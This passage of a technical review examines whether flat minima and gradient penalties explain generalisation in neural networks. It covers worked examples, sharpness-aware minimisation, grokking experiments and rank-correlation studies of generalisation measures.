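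A small case shows the mechanism. Suppose that three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are known to be 1 and the fourth is missing. The model is a product LRᵀ of two 2-by-2 matrices, and it can fit the three known entries with any value in the fourth place. At a perfect fit, each known entry in row i and column j contributes the squared length of row i of L plus the squared length of row j of R, and the Hessian trace is the average of these contributions. Minimising the trace over all factorisations gives:

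| Missing entry | Smallest possible trace | Rank of the completed matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.31 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 |

The flattest solution fills in the missing entry with a 1, which gives the only completion of rank one. This recovers the true matrix from three entries if that matrix has rank one, but it is wrong if the missing entry is really 0. Flatness helps in this problem when the true matrix has low rank, because the flattest solution has low rank too.

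The other success is regression with one input. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 result by Qiao and others about two-layer ReLU networks trained on noisy data. The result covers "stable" minima, where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η. As n grows, the generalisation gap at these minima shrinks to zero, and the squared error away from the ends of the data shrinks as n^(−4/5). That is nearly the best possible rate for functions whose slope changes by a limited total amount.

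The reason is that each ReLU unit adds a kink to the function. Let |aⱼ| be the change in slope at kink j, and let qⱼ be a weight that is large when many training inputs lie on both sides of the kink and small when nearly all lie on one side. Liang and colleagues prove that

Σⱼ |aⱼ| qⱼ ≤ λ/2 − ½ + (R + 1) · √(2L(w))

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and R is the largest possible length of an input. A flat network therefore can't have many strong kinks in the middle of the data, where it would need them to follow the noise. At the edges, qⱼ is close to zero and the limit is much weaker. With the edges included, Liang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) for this class of functions. The rate they prove for stable minima is slower, n^(−4/11) up to logarithmic factors.

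### Neurons that rarely fire

In high dimension, almost all of the data is near an edge. For inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, a unit that activates only within a distance h of the surface has a weight q of roughly h^(d+2). With h = 0.1, q is roughly 0.001 in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten. Such a unit can have very large weights and barely affect the curvature, because hardly any training examples activate it. The surface of a high-dimensional ball also has exponentially many separate caps, so a network can use a different unit for every few examples. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering".

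They prove that the gap of stable minima still goes to zero, but in the worst case it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). With ten inputs (d = 10), halving the gap can take 45 times as much data, and with fifty inputs about 47 million times as much. For networks with small weights, the corresponding guarantee is n^(−1/4) up to logarithmic factors, so halving that bound takes about 16 times as much data in any dimension.

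Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.9 reached a minimum where the largest eigenvalue stayed around 2.2, and each unit was active on at most 10 per cent of the examples. The squared error was 1.105, about the same as the noise variance of 1. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, all units stayed active and the error was 0.055. The paper labels both numbers as training errors, but they make sense only as distances from the noiseless function. The two runs differ in learning rate as well as weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

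The theory covers two-layer networks with inputs spread evenly over a ball. Real data often lies near a surface of much lower dimension, and it is an open question how quickly the guarantee weakens for such data.

### Convex losses

A weight that no training example uses is an extreme case of a unit that rarely fires. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, build a convex problem around such weights. They call a solution flat only if the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within a distance s of it.

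Each example in the problem is a list of random bits that switches each of 2ⁿ weights on or off, and one further weight is always on. The loss is ½ · max(0, D − s)², where D is the length of the vector of switched-on weights and s is a constant. With n training examples, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one weight was off in all of them. Setting that weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a training loss of zero, and the loss stays at zero under any change to the weights of length up to s. A new example switches that weight on half the time, and the loss is then ½(1 − s)². With s = ½, the population loss is 1/16.

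Setting the always-on weight to s and the others to 0 gives zero loss on every possible example, so this solution generalises perfectly. But it lies on the edge of the flat region, and moving outwards by δ raises the training loss by ½δ², the steepest rise possible for a loss with curvature of at most 1. The sharp solution thus generalises better than the flat one. Setting every weight to zero gives a flat solution that also generalises perfectly, so the example shows only that flatness isn't enough, not that it is harmful.

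Training methods that look for flat minima can also end at minima with high population loss. Schliserman and colleagues analyse gradient descent on the worst-case loss within a radius ρ. In their construction, the worst direction at each step is one that training hasn't yet used, and the step moves the weights by about η(ρ − s) in that direction. After T steps, the weights have moved a squared distance of about η²(ρ − s)²T, and the population loss is at least of that order. With η near 1 and ρ larger than s by about 1/√T, the population loss doesn't shrink, although the method reaches a flat minimum. SAM, which replaces the worst move with a move along the gradient, can end at a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists, and its population loss can be of order η²ρ²T when s = 0. By contrast, ordinary gradient descent generalises at the best possible rate when the loss is convex and smooth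 and some weights fit the data perfectly.

These are worst cases, and they require at least 2ⁿ weights for n training examples, far more than any real network has when n is 1,000. Schliserman and colleagues also leave open what happens when ρ is smaller than the flat radius s.

### Learning the product of two inputs

Wen, Li and Ma studied a less artificial problem. Each input has d coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and the correct answer is x₁x₂, the product of the first two. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and flatness is measured by the Hessian trace at a perfect fit. They found that small changes to the network can change whether the flattest solutions generalise. The table shows their proofs alongside experiments with d = 30 and 100 training examples. The experiments used a version of SAM that takes one example at a time and is known to favour a small trace.

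| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes, with enough examples | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Almost perfectly |

A bias is a constant added to a unit's input, which sets the threshold at which the unit activates. Without biases, a unit activates on about half of all inputs, so it can't single out one example. The trace then limits the total size of the weights, and about d log d examples are enough for the flattest solutions to generalise.

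With biases, a unit can activate on only one training example. For an active unit with output h and outgoing weight a, the gradient of the network's output with respect to that unit's weights and bias has squared length h² + a²(d + 1), which is at least 2√(d + 1) · |ah|. Since the active units' contributions ah must add up to 1 or −1, the trace is at least 2√(d + 1), however the units divide up the examples. A network with one unit per training example reaches this minimum but outputs zero on every new input. A network with four units that computes x₁x₂ everywhere also reaches it. In the experiment, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but SAM's solution generalised much worse.

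The networks with layer normalisation also have flattest solutions that memorise the training data, but SAM didn't find them. Something other than the trace must have led it to the solutions that generalise, and Wen and colleagues don't know what.

Harwani also considers the size of the weights on the same task. The memorising network has one unit for each training example xᵢ, with incoming weights r·xᵢ, bias −r(d − 1) and outgoing weight yᵢ/r, where r sets the scale. The generalising network has four units, one for each combination of signs of x₁ and x₂, each with bias −r and an outgoing weight of 1/r or −1/r. In both networks, each training example activates exactly one unit, which outputs r. The squared length of the gradient of the network's output is r² for the outgoing weight, d/r² for the incoming weights and 1/r² for the bias, so both networks have a trace of r² + (d + 1)/r².

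With d = 10 and r = 1, the trace is 1 + 10 + 1 = 12. The squared weight norm differs greatly. Each memorising unit contributes 10 + 81 + 1 = 92, and the four generalising units contribute 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 each, or 16 in total. For 100 distinct training examples:

| Quantity | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss and length of its gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Squared length of the output gradient, per training example | 12 | 12 |
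| Trace of the Hessian | 12 | 12 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 0.12 | At least 1 |
| Squared weight norm | 9,200 | 16 |
| Layer-normalised sharpness | 200 | 13 |
| Share of all 1,024 inputs it gets wrong | 90 per cent | 0 |

The gradients and the trace don't distinguish the two networks. The largest eigenvalue is smaller for the memorising network, which makes the wrong network look flatter. This happens because the memorising network's output gradients are perpendicular, which spreads the curvature over 100 directions. The generalising network reuses its units, so the gradients of many examples overlap and add up. The layer-normalised measure from *Normalized Flat Minima*, with the biases treated as a separate layer, correctly distinguishes the generalising network, but only because it includes the size of the weights.

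This also weakens Harwani's explanation of why SAM might help. Gradient descent can stay at a minimum if the largest Hessian eigenvalue λ there is below 2/η, while SAM requires λ(1 + γλ) to be below 2/η, where γ grows with the perturbation radius. Weight decay lowers r, which raises the curvature, so there is a range of r in which SAM leaves the memorising solution and gradient descent doesn't. But the theorem doesn't establish whether SAM would stay at the generalising solution. With 100 examples and equal r, SAM would leave the generalising solution first. Even if each network has the r that minimises its weight norm, the generalising network has the larger top eigenvalue, at least 1.44 compared with 1.05 for the memorising network.

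### Grokking

Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves quickly. It is a useful test because fitting and generalising happen far apart in training. Harwani trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113, using 30 per cent of the number pairs for training, and counted a run as successful when it reached 99 per cent accuracy on the remaining pairs.

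All 180 runs with SAM alone failed, across nine radii from 0.01 to 1.25, as did all 20 runs without regularisation. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99 per cent succeeded. The networks trained with SAM alone were by far the flattest. In the one-layer network for 97, the largest eigenvalue was about 0.00001 with SAM alone at a radius of 1.25, and 0.73 with weight decay and SAM at a radius of 1.

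Combining SAM with weight decay made the networks generalise sooner. The table gives the best radius for each setting. Each SAM step computes two gradients instead of one, so the last column shows half the speed-up.

| Setting | Epochs with weight decay | Epochs with SAM added | Speed-up in epochs | Speed-up per gradient computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, modulo 97 | 11,169 | 2,798 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
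| One layer, modulo 113 | 5,538 | 1,639 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Two layers, modulo 97 | 6,770 | 4,255 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Two layers, modulo 113 | 11,266 | 5,616 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In the two-layer networks, SAM needed fewer epochs but no less computation. Picking the best of nine radii after seeing the results, with five runs per radius, also makes the speed-ups look somewhat larger than they would be for a radius chosen in advance.

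*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion from similar experiments. It uses relative flatness, which multiplies the curvature of the last layer by the size of its weights and so doesn't change under rescaling. In a two-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, this measure stayed high while the network memorised and dropped sharply when it began to generalise. Neural collapse, the clustering of each class's internal representations, had already begun during memorisation. Han and colleagues also trained image and language models with a penalty on flat solutions, and these models generalised later than usual.

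Harwani's SAM-only runs don't contradict this, because a flat network that fails to generalise shows only that flatness isn't sufficient, and Han and colleagues never claim it is. Their theory also requires representative features: the training examples must cover the network's internal representations well enough to stand in for new data. Memorising networks probably don't meet this condition.

The runs that generalised without being flat are better evidence that flatness isn't necessary for generalisation. Harwani also computed the final networks' relative flatness, which is lower for flatter networks. For the one-layer network on addition modulo 97, it averaged 741 with weight decay and SAM at a radius of 1, and all five runs generalised. With SAM alone at a radius of 1.25, it averaged 0.06 and no run generalised.

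But relative flatness depends on how confident the network is. With cross-entropy, the measure contains the factor 1 − ‖p‖², where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and this factor shrinks quickly as one probability approaches 1. If a two-class network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, doubling its last-layer weights leaves every predicted class the same but makes the measure about 24 times smaller. Without weight decay, a network's weights and confidence can keep growing, which probably explains much of the SAM-only networks' extreme flatness. Comparing the measure across training methods is therefore unreliable, but Han and colleagues saw the drop within single runs.

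Their penalty experiments are a more direct test, but delayed generalisation doesn't show that flatness is necessary, because the networks still generalise. The delays are evidence that sharpness slows the transition, which fits the speed-ups Harwani measured when adding SAM to weight decay.

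## What sharpness-aware minimisation does, and what it gains

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the best-known training method built on the idea that models in flat regions of the loss surface generalise better. To a first approximation, it also penalises the weight gradient norm, so experiments with it test both parts of the argument in *PACE*. Researchers have measured its gains many times in image classification but still disagree about what causes them.

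### One step, two gradients

Foret and colleagues set out to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss. They minimise

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

plus weight decay, which replaces the term R from their theorem. Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too much computation, so SAM estimates it. It computes the gradient g = ∇L(w) and moves a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖. There it computes a second gradient, g′. It then returns to w and subtracts η·g′, where η is the learning rate. Both gradients normally use the same small batch of examples.

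For example, the loss L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²) has curvature 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second. At (0.1, 0.1) the gradient is (1, 0.1), with length 1.005. With ρ = 0.05, the uphill move leads to (0.1498, 0.1050), where the gradient is (1.498, 0.105), so the steep component is about 50 per cent larger and the flat one about 5 per cent larger. With η = 0.04, an ordinary gradient step from (0.1, 0.1) leads to (0.060, 0.096) and a SAM step to (0.040, 0.096).

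In a direction with curvature h, the gradient grows by the fraction ρh/‖g‖. SAM therefore moves faster down directions with higher curvature, and this effect strengthens as the gradient shrinks, because the uphill step always has length ρ.

### A penalty on the length of the gradient

A first-order expansion of the second gradient gives

g′ ≈ g + ρHg/‖g‖

The last term is the gradient of ρ‖∇L‖, so to first order SAM descends on L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖, the training loss plus a penalty on the weight gradient norm in the strict sense. For a quadratic loss the expansion of g′ is exact, so the increase of (0.498, 0.005) in the example above comes entirely from the penalty.

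Zhao, Zhang and Hu made the penalty explicit in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022). Suppose the penalty has strength s, and a second gradient at distance r uphill serves to estimate its slope. The update then uses

(1 − s/r)·g + (s/r)·g′

SAM is the case s = r = ρ. Other choices separate the strength of the penalty from the distance at which the method probes the loss.

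Another way to penalise the gradient is to differentiate through it (double backpropagation). *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (Dash, Abdi and colleagues, 2026) builds this into an optimiser that also uses curvature information. In *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2023) found that estimating the penalty from an uphill move takes less computation than calculating it exactly and leads to better generalisation. Foret and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they restored the second-order terms that SAM leaves out.

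Ordinary gradient descent already carries a weak penalty of this kind, as Barrett and Dherin showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020). A gradient step moves in a straight line, while the path of steepest descent curves. Following that curved path for a time η on the modified loss

L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

leads to the same point as a single gradient step on L, up to an error of order η³. The penalty adds (η/2)Hg to the gradient, and this correction cancels the bend in the path. With η = 0.04 and a gradient of length 1, the implicit penalty is 0.01, against 0.05 for SAM with ρ = 0.05. With a gradient of length 0.1 the two are 0.0001 and 0.005. SAM's correction is the larger one whenever the gradient is shorter than 2ρ/η, which is 2.5 here.

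Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that the implicit penalty in small-batch training is η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients. This penalty can be large even when the full gradient is zero. For the earlier pair of examples with gradients −1 and +1, the implicit penalty is zero in full-batch training and η/4 when training on one example at a time.

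That difference suggests why small batches might generalise better, and Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested the idea in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2022). They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 using all the training images at every step, which removes the batch noise. With longer training, gradient clipping and a penalty on the squared batch gradients, they reached about 95 per cent test accuracy, roughly the same as small-batch training. Because they changed several things at once, the result can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

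### First-order flatness

All these penalties are zero at a perfect fit. Gradient norm aware minimisation (GAM), a 2023 method by Xingxuan Zhang and others, avoids this by penalising the length of the longest loss gradient within distance ρ of the weights. They call ρ times that length first-order flatness, although larger values mean a sharper region.

First-order flatness is ρ times the largest gradient norm within distance ρ of the current weights. It is always at least as large as the worst-case sharpness, because the loss can't rise by more than the distance moved times the steepest slope on the way. For example, the gradient of ½(10w₁² + w₂²) is zero at the minimum but has length 0.5 at a distance of 0.05 along the steep direction. With ρ = 0.05, first-order flatness at the minimum is therefore 0.025, and worst-case sharpness is 0.0125. Near any minimum, for small ρ, first-order flatness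 is about ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so penalising nearby gradients close to a perfect fit also penalises curvature.

### What SAM does near a minimum

Describing SAM as a gradient penalty has the same problem. Wen and colleagues point out that ρ‖∇L‖ is zero at every minimum, so which minimum SAM reaches depends on terms of order ρ².

SAM omits a term that matters at that order. The uphill point w + ρg/‖g‖ depends on w, so the exact gradient of the loss there with respect to w includes a term for this dependence, with a size proportional to ρ²/‖g‖. In the example, the missing term at (0.1, 0.1) is about (0.002, −0.002), which is negligible. At (0.001, 0.001), the gradient is a hundred times shorter and the missing term is (0.22, −0.22), while the gradient that SAM uses is (0.51, 0.006).

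Including the term would reverse the sign of the flat component, so each step would push w₂ away from the minimum. This would turn the gradient towards the flat direction, where an uphill move raises the loss least. In this way, minimising the loss along the gradient direction can favour minima that are still very sharp in other directions. SAM's actual update instead turns the gradient towards the steepest direction.

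Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, worked out where this leads on a quadratic loss. For almost every random start, if η is below 1/(2λ), SAM ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum along the steepest direction, at a distance of

ηρλ/(2 − ηλ)

where λ is the largest curvature. In the example this is 0.0125. At w₁ = 0.0125 the gradient is 0.125, the uphill move leads to 0.0625, and the gradient there is 0.625. Multiplying by η = 0.04 gives a step of 0.025, which ends at −0.0125.

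When the curvature of the loss varies, the jumps also push the weights sideways. Let L = ½λ(u)v², a valley along the line v = 0 whose walls get less steep as u increases. Gradient descent stops when it reaches v = 0, because the sideways slope ½λ′(u)v² is zero there. SAM takes its second gradient at v = 0.0625, where that slope isn't zero. If λ starts at 10 and falls by 1 for each unit of u, each step moves u by about 0.00008 towards the flatter part. Lowering the curvature from 10 to 9 therefore takes roughly 13,000 steps, while 200 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 take about 78,000.

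Wen and colleagues proved the general version for full-batch SAM. The weights first follow ordinary gradient descent to the valley of minima. Then, in a much longer phase of order 1/(ηρ²) steps, they move along the valley in the direction that lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The theorem assumes that the minima form a smooth connected surface, that the largest eigenvalue stays separate from the second largest, and that the loss has four continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks. It also requires ρ to be small compared with η, but the common settings ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.1 differ only by a factor of two.

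The stricter stability condition that Harwani used is another reason why SAM leaves sharp minima. If SAM's uphill move is ρ times the gradient, without dividing by the gradient's length, then with η = 0.04 and ρ = 0.05 the limit on curvature is about 23, compared with 50 for gradient descent. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to networks with enough weights to reach zero training loss.

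### Why the batch size matters

Wen and colleagues also found that SAM with one example per step lowers the trace of the Hessian instead of its largest eigenvalue. With squared loss, this happens because the Hessian for a single example at a perfect fit has only one non-zero eigenvalue, ‖gᵢ‖². The worst move of length ρ therefore raises that example's loss by ½ρ²‖gᵢ‖², which averages over the examples to ½ρ² times the trace. With the full batch, all examples share a single move, and the worst one raises the average loss by ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue.

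The two versions can favour different networks. Full-batch SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue. In Harwani's example, the memorising network looked flatter by that measure, but both networks had the same trace.

Most people train with batches of a hundred or more examples, which neither theorem covers. The proofs rely on the gradient lining up with the steepest direction, and Wen and colleagues say this may not happen with batches of intermediate size.

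### Convergence with a fixed radius

Because SAM keeps jumping across the minimum, its loss gradient doesn't shrink to zero. Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, prove that full-batch SAM on a smooth loss with curvature at most β brings the gradient down to any length above βρ in a limited number of steps. They also show that on the loss ½βx² with learning rate η = 1/β, the gradient's length settles at exactly βρ. With β = 10 and ρ = 0.05, this length is 0.5, while ordinary gradient descent with the same learning rate reaches the minimum in one step.

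A network trained with SAM may end with a larger loss gradient than one trained normally, even though SAM acts approximately as a gradient penalty throughout training. The final weight gradient norm is therefore an unreliable measure of how strongly a training method penalised gradients.

Adly and Le remove the floor by shortening the uphill move once the gradient is small. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, gradient descent took 87,228 gradient computations to bring the gradient below 10⁻⁸, and the modified SAM took 174,433, about twice as many. With ordinary SAM, the gradient was still 0.003 after 800,001 computations. Adly and Le don't claim that either form of SAM finds a flatter minimum.

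The floor seems to matter little for accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) analysed a SAM variant whose uphill move is proportional to the gradient, and proved that it converges about as fast as ordinary stochastic gradient descent if the radius shrinks slowly during training. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, the test error was 4.75 per cent with ordinary training, 3.94 per cent with standard SAM and 4.15 per cent when the uphill move was a constant multiple of the gradient. On CIFAR-100, the two forms of SAM had nearly identical test errors, at 19.22 and 19.30 per cent.

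### How well SAM finds the worst point

SAM computes its second gradient at the perturbed weights but applies it at the original weights w, which is odd if the purpose is to move away from the nearby point with the highest loss. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that this works because the second gradient is closer than the first to the direction from w to that point.

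The quadratic example agrees with them. At (0.1, 0.1), the first gradient is 5.7 degrees from the steep axis, the second gradient is 4.0 degrees from it, and the direction to the true worst point within 0.05 is 3.9 degrees from it. Chen and Zhou prove a similar statement, at large enough distances, for losses with positive curvature in every direction. Trained networks usually have many flat directions and some with negative curvature, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In plots of the loss around an image classifier during training, SAM's second gradient pointed closer to the high-loss region than the first, but it was often still well off, and how far off varied a lot during training.

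Their remedy, XSAM, tries 20 to 40 directions in the plane spanned by the uphill move and the final gradient, and steps away from the direction where the loss is highest. It searches only once per epoch, so a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours instead of 2.40.

They also tested a fixed mixture of the two gradients, which has the same form as Zhao, Zhang and Hu's gradient penalty. With the best fixed weight, the mixture beat SAM on CIFAR-100, but XSAM did better.

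### Gains in accuracy

SAM computes two gradients per step, so in their CIFAR experiments Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs and reported the better of its two results. With simple data augmentation and 200 epochs, SAM cut the test error of a wide residual network from 3.5 to 2.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8 to 16.5 per cent on CIFAR-100.

SAM helped less when the network already had strong regularisation. It cut the CIFAR-100 error of PyramidNet, a very deep network trained with heavy augmentation, from 14.6 to 11.6 per cent. When training also used ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs layers, the error was 10.6 per cent without SAM and 10.3 per cent with it.

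Their results on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, allow a direct comparison between methods using the same amount of computation. The table lists test errors in per cent, and each SAM epoch counts as two gradient passes over the data.

| Network | Gradient passes over the data | SAM | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 22.5 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 400 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
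| ResNet-101 | 200 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 400 | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 19.2 | 20.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 400 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

At 200 passes, SAM was slightly worse than ordinary training for the smallest network. It gained more with longer training and larger networks, partly because the larger networks overfitted under ordinary training between 200 and 400 passes. With 400 passes, SAM beat the best ordinary run of any length by 0.9 points for ResNet-50, 1.5 for ResNet-101 and 1.8 for ResNet-152.

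SAM helped most when the labels were wrong. Foret and colleagues gave a fraction of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and tested on correct ones. With 40 per cent noise, accuracy rose from 68.8 per cent under ordinary training to 93.4 per cent under SAM, and with 80 per cent noise from 26.2 to 77.9 per cent. But SAM only delays memorisation of the wrong labels. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks for longer with SAM and 60 per cent noise, the networks eventually fit those labels too, and their test error rose as they did so. The benefit appears long before the network fits its data, so the theorems about SAM near a minimum can't fully account for it.

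Chen and Zhou's more recent comparison is consistent with the early results. Their test accuracies for a ResNet-18, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | SAM | XSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.15 | 96.59 | 96.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.55 | 80.93 | 81.24 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 57.02 | 62.81 | 63.82 |

Two other architectures gave similar results. Across all three, SAM's lead over ordinary training was 0.4 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 to 2.6 on CIFAR-100 and 4.4 to 5.8 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These leads are probably inflated, because Chen and Zhou tuned the learning rate and weight decay for SAM and then reused those settings for the other methods where they could. XSAM's gain over SAM is much smaller, at 0.2 points for a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet.

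### The bound and flatness don't explain the gains

SAM was originally justified by the PAC-Bayesian bound of Foret and colleagues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked whether the bound ranks training methods correctly. The bound is tightest for random noise in the weights, looser for the worst-case change to the weights over the whole training set, and looser still when each batch gets its own worst-case change. If a tighter bound meant better generalisation, random noise would help most and SAM on separate batches least.

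They found the reverse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random noise improved test error only marginally, and SAM with one uphill move for the full training set didn't improve it substantially. Only SAM with a separate uphill move for each batch of 128 examples improved it substantially. Foret and colleagues had also found that accuracy improves as fewer examples share an uphill move.

At the same batch size, SAM produces flatter networks than ordinary training, and the difference can be large. For one network on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues measured a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. But when batch sizes differ, the flatter network doesn't always generalise better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared SAM in batches of 1,024 with ordinary training in batches of 128, measuring worst-case sharpness on groups of 128 examples. Both networks fitted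 the training data perfectly, and the SAM network was flatter but had the higher test error, 6.80 against 6.17 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 28.31 against 25.06 per cent on CIFAR-100. They used the same weight decay throughout and didn't rescale any weights, so the usual objection about rescaling doesn't explain the result.

A better estimate of the worst point seems to help a little, but by far less than SAM's lead over ordinary training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether small groups help because one gradient step finds the worst point more accurately when fewer examples are involved. They took ten uphill steps instead of one, and the test error didn't noticeably improve. Chen and Zhou also found that extra steps don't help ordinary SAM, whose accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 80.93 per cent with one uphill step and 80.65 with four. XSAM, which uses the extra steps differently, reached 81.37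 per cent with four.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion look for the explanation in the path that training takes. They study a diagonal linear network, which predicts with a linear function of the inputs but builds each coefficient from squared weights. Gradient descent on this model tends to find sparse solutions, with few non-zero coefficients, if the starting weights are small. With one example per uphill move, SAM has the same effect as shrinking the starting weights by a factor of roughly e^(−ρS), where S is the training loss summed over the run. With one shared move for all n examples, the exponent is n times smaller. If S = 10, ρ = 0.1 and n = 100, the factors are about 0.37 and 0.99. So SAM with one example per move generalises better when the true function is sparse, and the effect is stronger when the loss falls more slowly, because S is then larger. The objective has the same value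 at every perfect fit in this model, so the advantage must come from the path.

SAM can reach a worse solution on other problems. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) studies diagonal linear networks trained for classification rather than regression. With one layer, SAM reaches the same solution as gradient descent. With two layers and a single training example, SAM can shrink the coefficients to zero from some starting points, or settle on the weaker of the two input features while gradient descent picks the stronger one.

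For real networks, the timing of SAM matters more than the theory of a single path suggests. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used SAM for up to the first 70 per cent of a CIFAR-100 run and then switched to ordinary training, the network did no better than with ordinary training alone. Using SAM only for about the last 10 per cent, with a larger radius than usual, clearly lowered the test error. On CIFAR-10, the weights after this late phase lay in the same valley of the loss as the weights ordinary training had found.

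## Correlations across large sets of trained models

Another way to test the link is to train hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings, compute a flatness or gradient measure for each, and check whether networks with lower values also have smaller generalisation gaps. This method can be applied to networks that no theorem covers. Its main weakness is that a training setting can change both the measure and the gap, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other.

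### Rank correlation

Most of these studies report Kendall's rank correlation, τ. A measure ranks a pair of networks correctly if the one with the higher value also has the larger gap. τ is the number of pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a reversed ranking.

Suppose that five networks turn out as follows:

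| Network | Learning rate | Sharpness | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 50 | 11 |
| B | 0.01 | 40 | 12 |
| C | 0.1 | 12 | 7 |
| D | 0.1 | 10 | 8 |
| E | 0.1 | 8 | 5 |

The sharper network has the larger gap in eight of the ten pairs, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. These eight include all six pairs with different learning rates, but only two of the four pairs with the same learning rate, as we would expect by chance. The higher learning rate lowered both the sharpness and the gap. Once we know the learning rate, sharpness doesn't help us predict the gap.

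This can easily happen in practice, because high learning rates keep gradient descent out of sharp minima.

### Ten thousand image classifiers

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main set had 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser.

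To reduce spurious correlations, they also computed a second score, Ψ. They calculated τ within each group of three networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the values over the groups and then over the seven settings. A measure that tracked depth perfectly but was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.36 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

Each run stopped when the training loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of epochs, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss could have predicted the generalisation gap. Even with this stopping rule, the small remaining differences in training loss had a τ of 0.15 with the gap. Comparisons of gradient norms also need networks trained to the same loss.

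| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random-noise sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Variance of the gradients after one epoch | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.07 | 0.05 |
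| Bound based on the largest singular value of each layer | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The best measure was based on how far the weights can move, each in proportion to its own size, before the training error reaches 10 per cent. Its Ψ was slightly higher than that of ranking the models by the true gap plus noise. It did well when only the depth (0.82), learning rate (0.76) or weight decay (0.74) changed, but poorly when only the dropout changed (0.15).

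The bound based on singular values tended to be larger for networks with smaller generalisation gaps, the opposite of what a useful predictor would show. It resembles a proven generalisation bound, so a quantity's appearance in a theorem is weak evidence that it predicts the gap.

The variance of the gradients at the end of training correlated positively with the generalisation gap for all seven settings, from 0.12 for dropout to 0.45 for batch size. This variance measures the spread of the gradients, whereas *PACE* uses the weight gradient norm. The result supports a link between small, similar gradients and small gaps when networks fit the same data to the same loss. The link may not hold when the data differ, because Wang and Mao's networks also ended training with little spread in their gradients after memorising wrong labels.

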